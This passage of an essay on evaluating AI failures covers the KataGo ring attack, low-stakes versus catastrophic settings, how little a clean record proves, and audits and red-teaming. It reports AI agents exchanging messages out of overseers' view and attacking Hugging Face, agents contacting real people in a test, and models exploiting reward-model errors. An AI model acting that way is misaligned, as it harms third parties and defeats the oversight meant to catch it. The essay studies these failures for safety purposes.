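Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to search. If an engine always answers the same moves the same way, anyone with the record of a game it lost can try to repeat that game. A member of Wang's team mentioned this method in the LessWrong discussion where Wu explained the ring error. Once an ordinary failure is published, attackers can therefore use it until the developer fixes it.

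### Whether attackers can get the access they need

A common objection is that the KataGo attack required unusual access. Wang and colleagues could query a frozen copy of the engine as often as they liked, and their training took about 53,000 hours on a V100 graphics processor. In the same LessWrong discussion, one commenter doubted that finding a way to beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by querying a simulated copy of him millions of times would count as beating him. Another replied that chess players already prepare with computers and still have to learn a general idea and apply it to new positions.

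For deployment, it matters whether an attacker could do the same to a system that people rely on, not who deserves the credit. At an assumed price of one dollar an hour, the computing would cost about $53,000, which an organised group could afford and would only have to pay once. People who learn the ring attack, such as Kellin Pelrine, need no computer to use it, and it has worked even against Fine Art, whose code is not public. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop a method on an open system and then use it on a closed one.

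Limiting access to a model still gives some protection. The adversary rarely beat engines it had not trained against. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit and record queries, block suspicious accounts and change the model. On a closely monitored service, the operator might have noticed Pelrine's many failed attempts at one of the newer ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a system while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, but did not test any. Such defences would be hard to apply to a model with public weights, because the attacker can keep practising on an old copy.

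Restricting access makes the first attack harder, but it protects much less once somebody can explain the method in words. Monitoring works best against attackers who need practice or have to repeat the attack many times, and it helps much less if a single success does all the damage.

### Low stakes and catastrophes

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano bases a distinction on this difference. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, and only average performance counts, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In such a situation, if people start using the system differently, it may do badly for a while, but it learns from the new cases before anything irreversible happens.

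Christiano also states this as a formula. Compare the system with an aligned one, meaning one that does what its operators want. The goal is to keep the total loss relative to the aligned system below

C × ρ × k × √T

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay before the system can learn from a decision (counted in decisions), and C is a constant. The average loss per decision is then at most C × ρ × k / √T, so it halves when the number of decisions quadruples. The bound is useful only if ρ × k, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

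Christiano acknowledges that such bounds are proven for simpler learning problems but not for neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for them in practice. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence partly support him, because KataGo quickly learned to beat each new adversary, though later adversaries found new ways to win. If each successful attack makes an engine lose only a few games, repeated repair is a reasonable policy, even though it never produces an engine that attackers can't beat.

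The argument also assumes that somebody can evaluate each decision correctly. If the training rewards answers that merely please people, more data will make the system better at pleasing them. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through many small changes that humans don't understand. In low-stakes uses, ordinary failures that overseers can't recognise therefore deserve priority, because overseers can correct the others as they appear.

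Christiano calls the other half of the problem "handling catastrophes", where even one failure is too many and retraining afterwards comes too late. Failures found by search matter most in these cases, because the alternative is to wait until one happens in use.

The same model can work in both low-stakes and high-stakes settings. A coding agent is usually in a low-stakes setting when a programmer reviews its work, but in a high-stakes one when it can change a bank's live systems unsupervised. Slow oversight can also raise the stakes. OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages nearly ten weeks before OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face. A delay that long makes k very large for agents that work day and night.

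### How much a clean record can prove

When even one failure is unacceptable, developers would like to cite a long period without failures as evidence that a system is safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

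That is the best case, and if some deaths occur, measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Even a test with only a 50% chance of detecting that the cars were 20% safer than humans would take about 5 billion miles. Safety takes longer to measure in safer systems because there are fewer failures to count. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend new testing methods, along with rules that regulators can change as the technology develops.

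Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They ask what an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. With one standard way of representing such ignorance, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. An observer would have to see a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years for a single machine, before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

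Other evidence, such as the developer's record with earlier systems, can support a stronger claim, but a short record doesn't help much either. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, the same kind of observer should give the next attempt a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that has released ten models without a disaster would have about a 92% chance of avoiding one with the next model. This assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when each is much more capable than the last.

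A system's clean record also applies only to the conditions it ran in. Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody knows how to use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still held their main view 18 years later. Cheap computing had by then made it possible to simulate much longer tests, but one new limit was whether testers could trust the program that decided which results were correct. The same limit applies when one language model checks another's answers. Even a test of a billion answers would prove little if the checking model accepted the tested model's errors.

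### How rare triggers become common without an attacker

A change in how people use a system can make a rare trigger common. KataGo's tendency to pass too early was harmless under human rules, but moving the engine from a human server to a computer tournament could have unintentionally exposed the flaw. Similarly, running KataGo on a slow phone can bring back errors that deeper search would have corrected.

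A model's failure rate can rise even if the model doesn't change. If a trigger appears in 1% of uses instead of 0.01%, the rate of failures it causes rises 100-fold. For instance, a company that starts giving its agents harder tasks could see much more rule-breaking than it expected from earlier tests.

The other route is optimisation against the system's judgement. Developers often train one AI system to satisfy another, such as a *reward model*, which rates answers during training. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* warns that the system in training will get higher ratings by exploiting errors in the reward model than by doing the intended task. It can learn to do this without prior information about the errors, just as Wang and colleagues' adversary learned to build rings because doing so won games.

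Even simple selection can have this effect. Suppose a judge gives a bad answer its highest rating once in 10,000 cases. Someone who checks a few hundred ratings at random will probably never see this happen. But if a program generates 10,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating, the chance that at least one of them triggers the error is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

If no good answer is rated as highly as a bad one, the program will choose the bad one. Training can go further, because each success makes similar answers more likely.

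When an AI system is the judge, ordinary training can act as a search for its blind spots, even though everyone involved wants it to judge well. This weakens the case for treating failures found by search as a problem only when there are attackers. For oversight by AI, I would therefore prioritize targeted search for failures, even in a company with no adversaries.

### What incident reports, audits and red teams can reveal

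Incident reports cover failures that happened and somebody recognised. They are the best way to learn about kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. They can also explain causes. For example, METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and explained why the agents joined in, which it could not have done from a count of failures.

Most incident reports, like the posts by KataGo's users, don't give a failure rate because they leave out the number of uses that went well. AISI's report on its July 2026 test is more useful because it also counts the runs without unsanctioned actions. Reports also depend on people connecting what they see. OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' messages in May, but no effective response followed.

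In a random audit, auditors check a sample of uses whether or not anyone has complained. This can reveal failures that users like or don't notice, and it lets auditors estimate how often failures occur. OpenAI does something similar before releasing a model by replaying real conversations. These replays can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and they miss any failure that the checking model doesn't recognise. Auditors can estimate how much the checking model misses by planting failures in the sample, but only for kinds of failure they already know about.

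An audit might have caught the agents' messages before the attack. If OpenAI had launched 50,000 agents and 1,200 of them had exchanged messages, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 91% chance of including at least one of those 1,200. A small sample would probably have been enough, though someone would have had to read the very long transcripts while the test was still running. A sample of 100 ordinary Go games would be almost useless for finding rings, because rings are far rarer.

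*Red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately attack a system, can find failures that are too rare for an audit to catch. It shows that a failure is possible and roughly how much effort it takes to cause, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use. An unsuccessful attack is limited evidence of safety, since a different attacker may succeed, as happened with KataGo.

Tests of this kind can themselves do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and those that contacted real people during AISI's exercise were all taking part in hacking tests. Testers who remove safeguards need to watch the runs closely and be able to stop them at once.

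The methods are more informative together. Once a red team has found a trigger, auditors can search records of ordinary use for it, which is much easier than looking for unknown failures. For KataGo, they could write a program to find large rings in an archive of server games, then check how the engine judges them. This would replace Wu's estimate of 0.1% with a count and show how often KataGo fails when a ring appears without anyone trying to build one.
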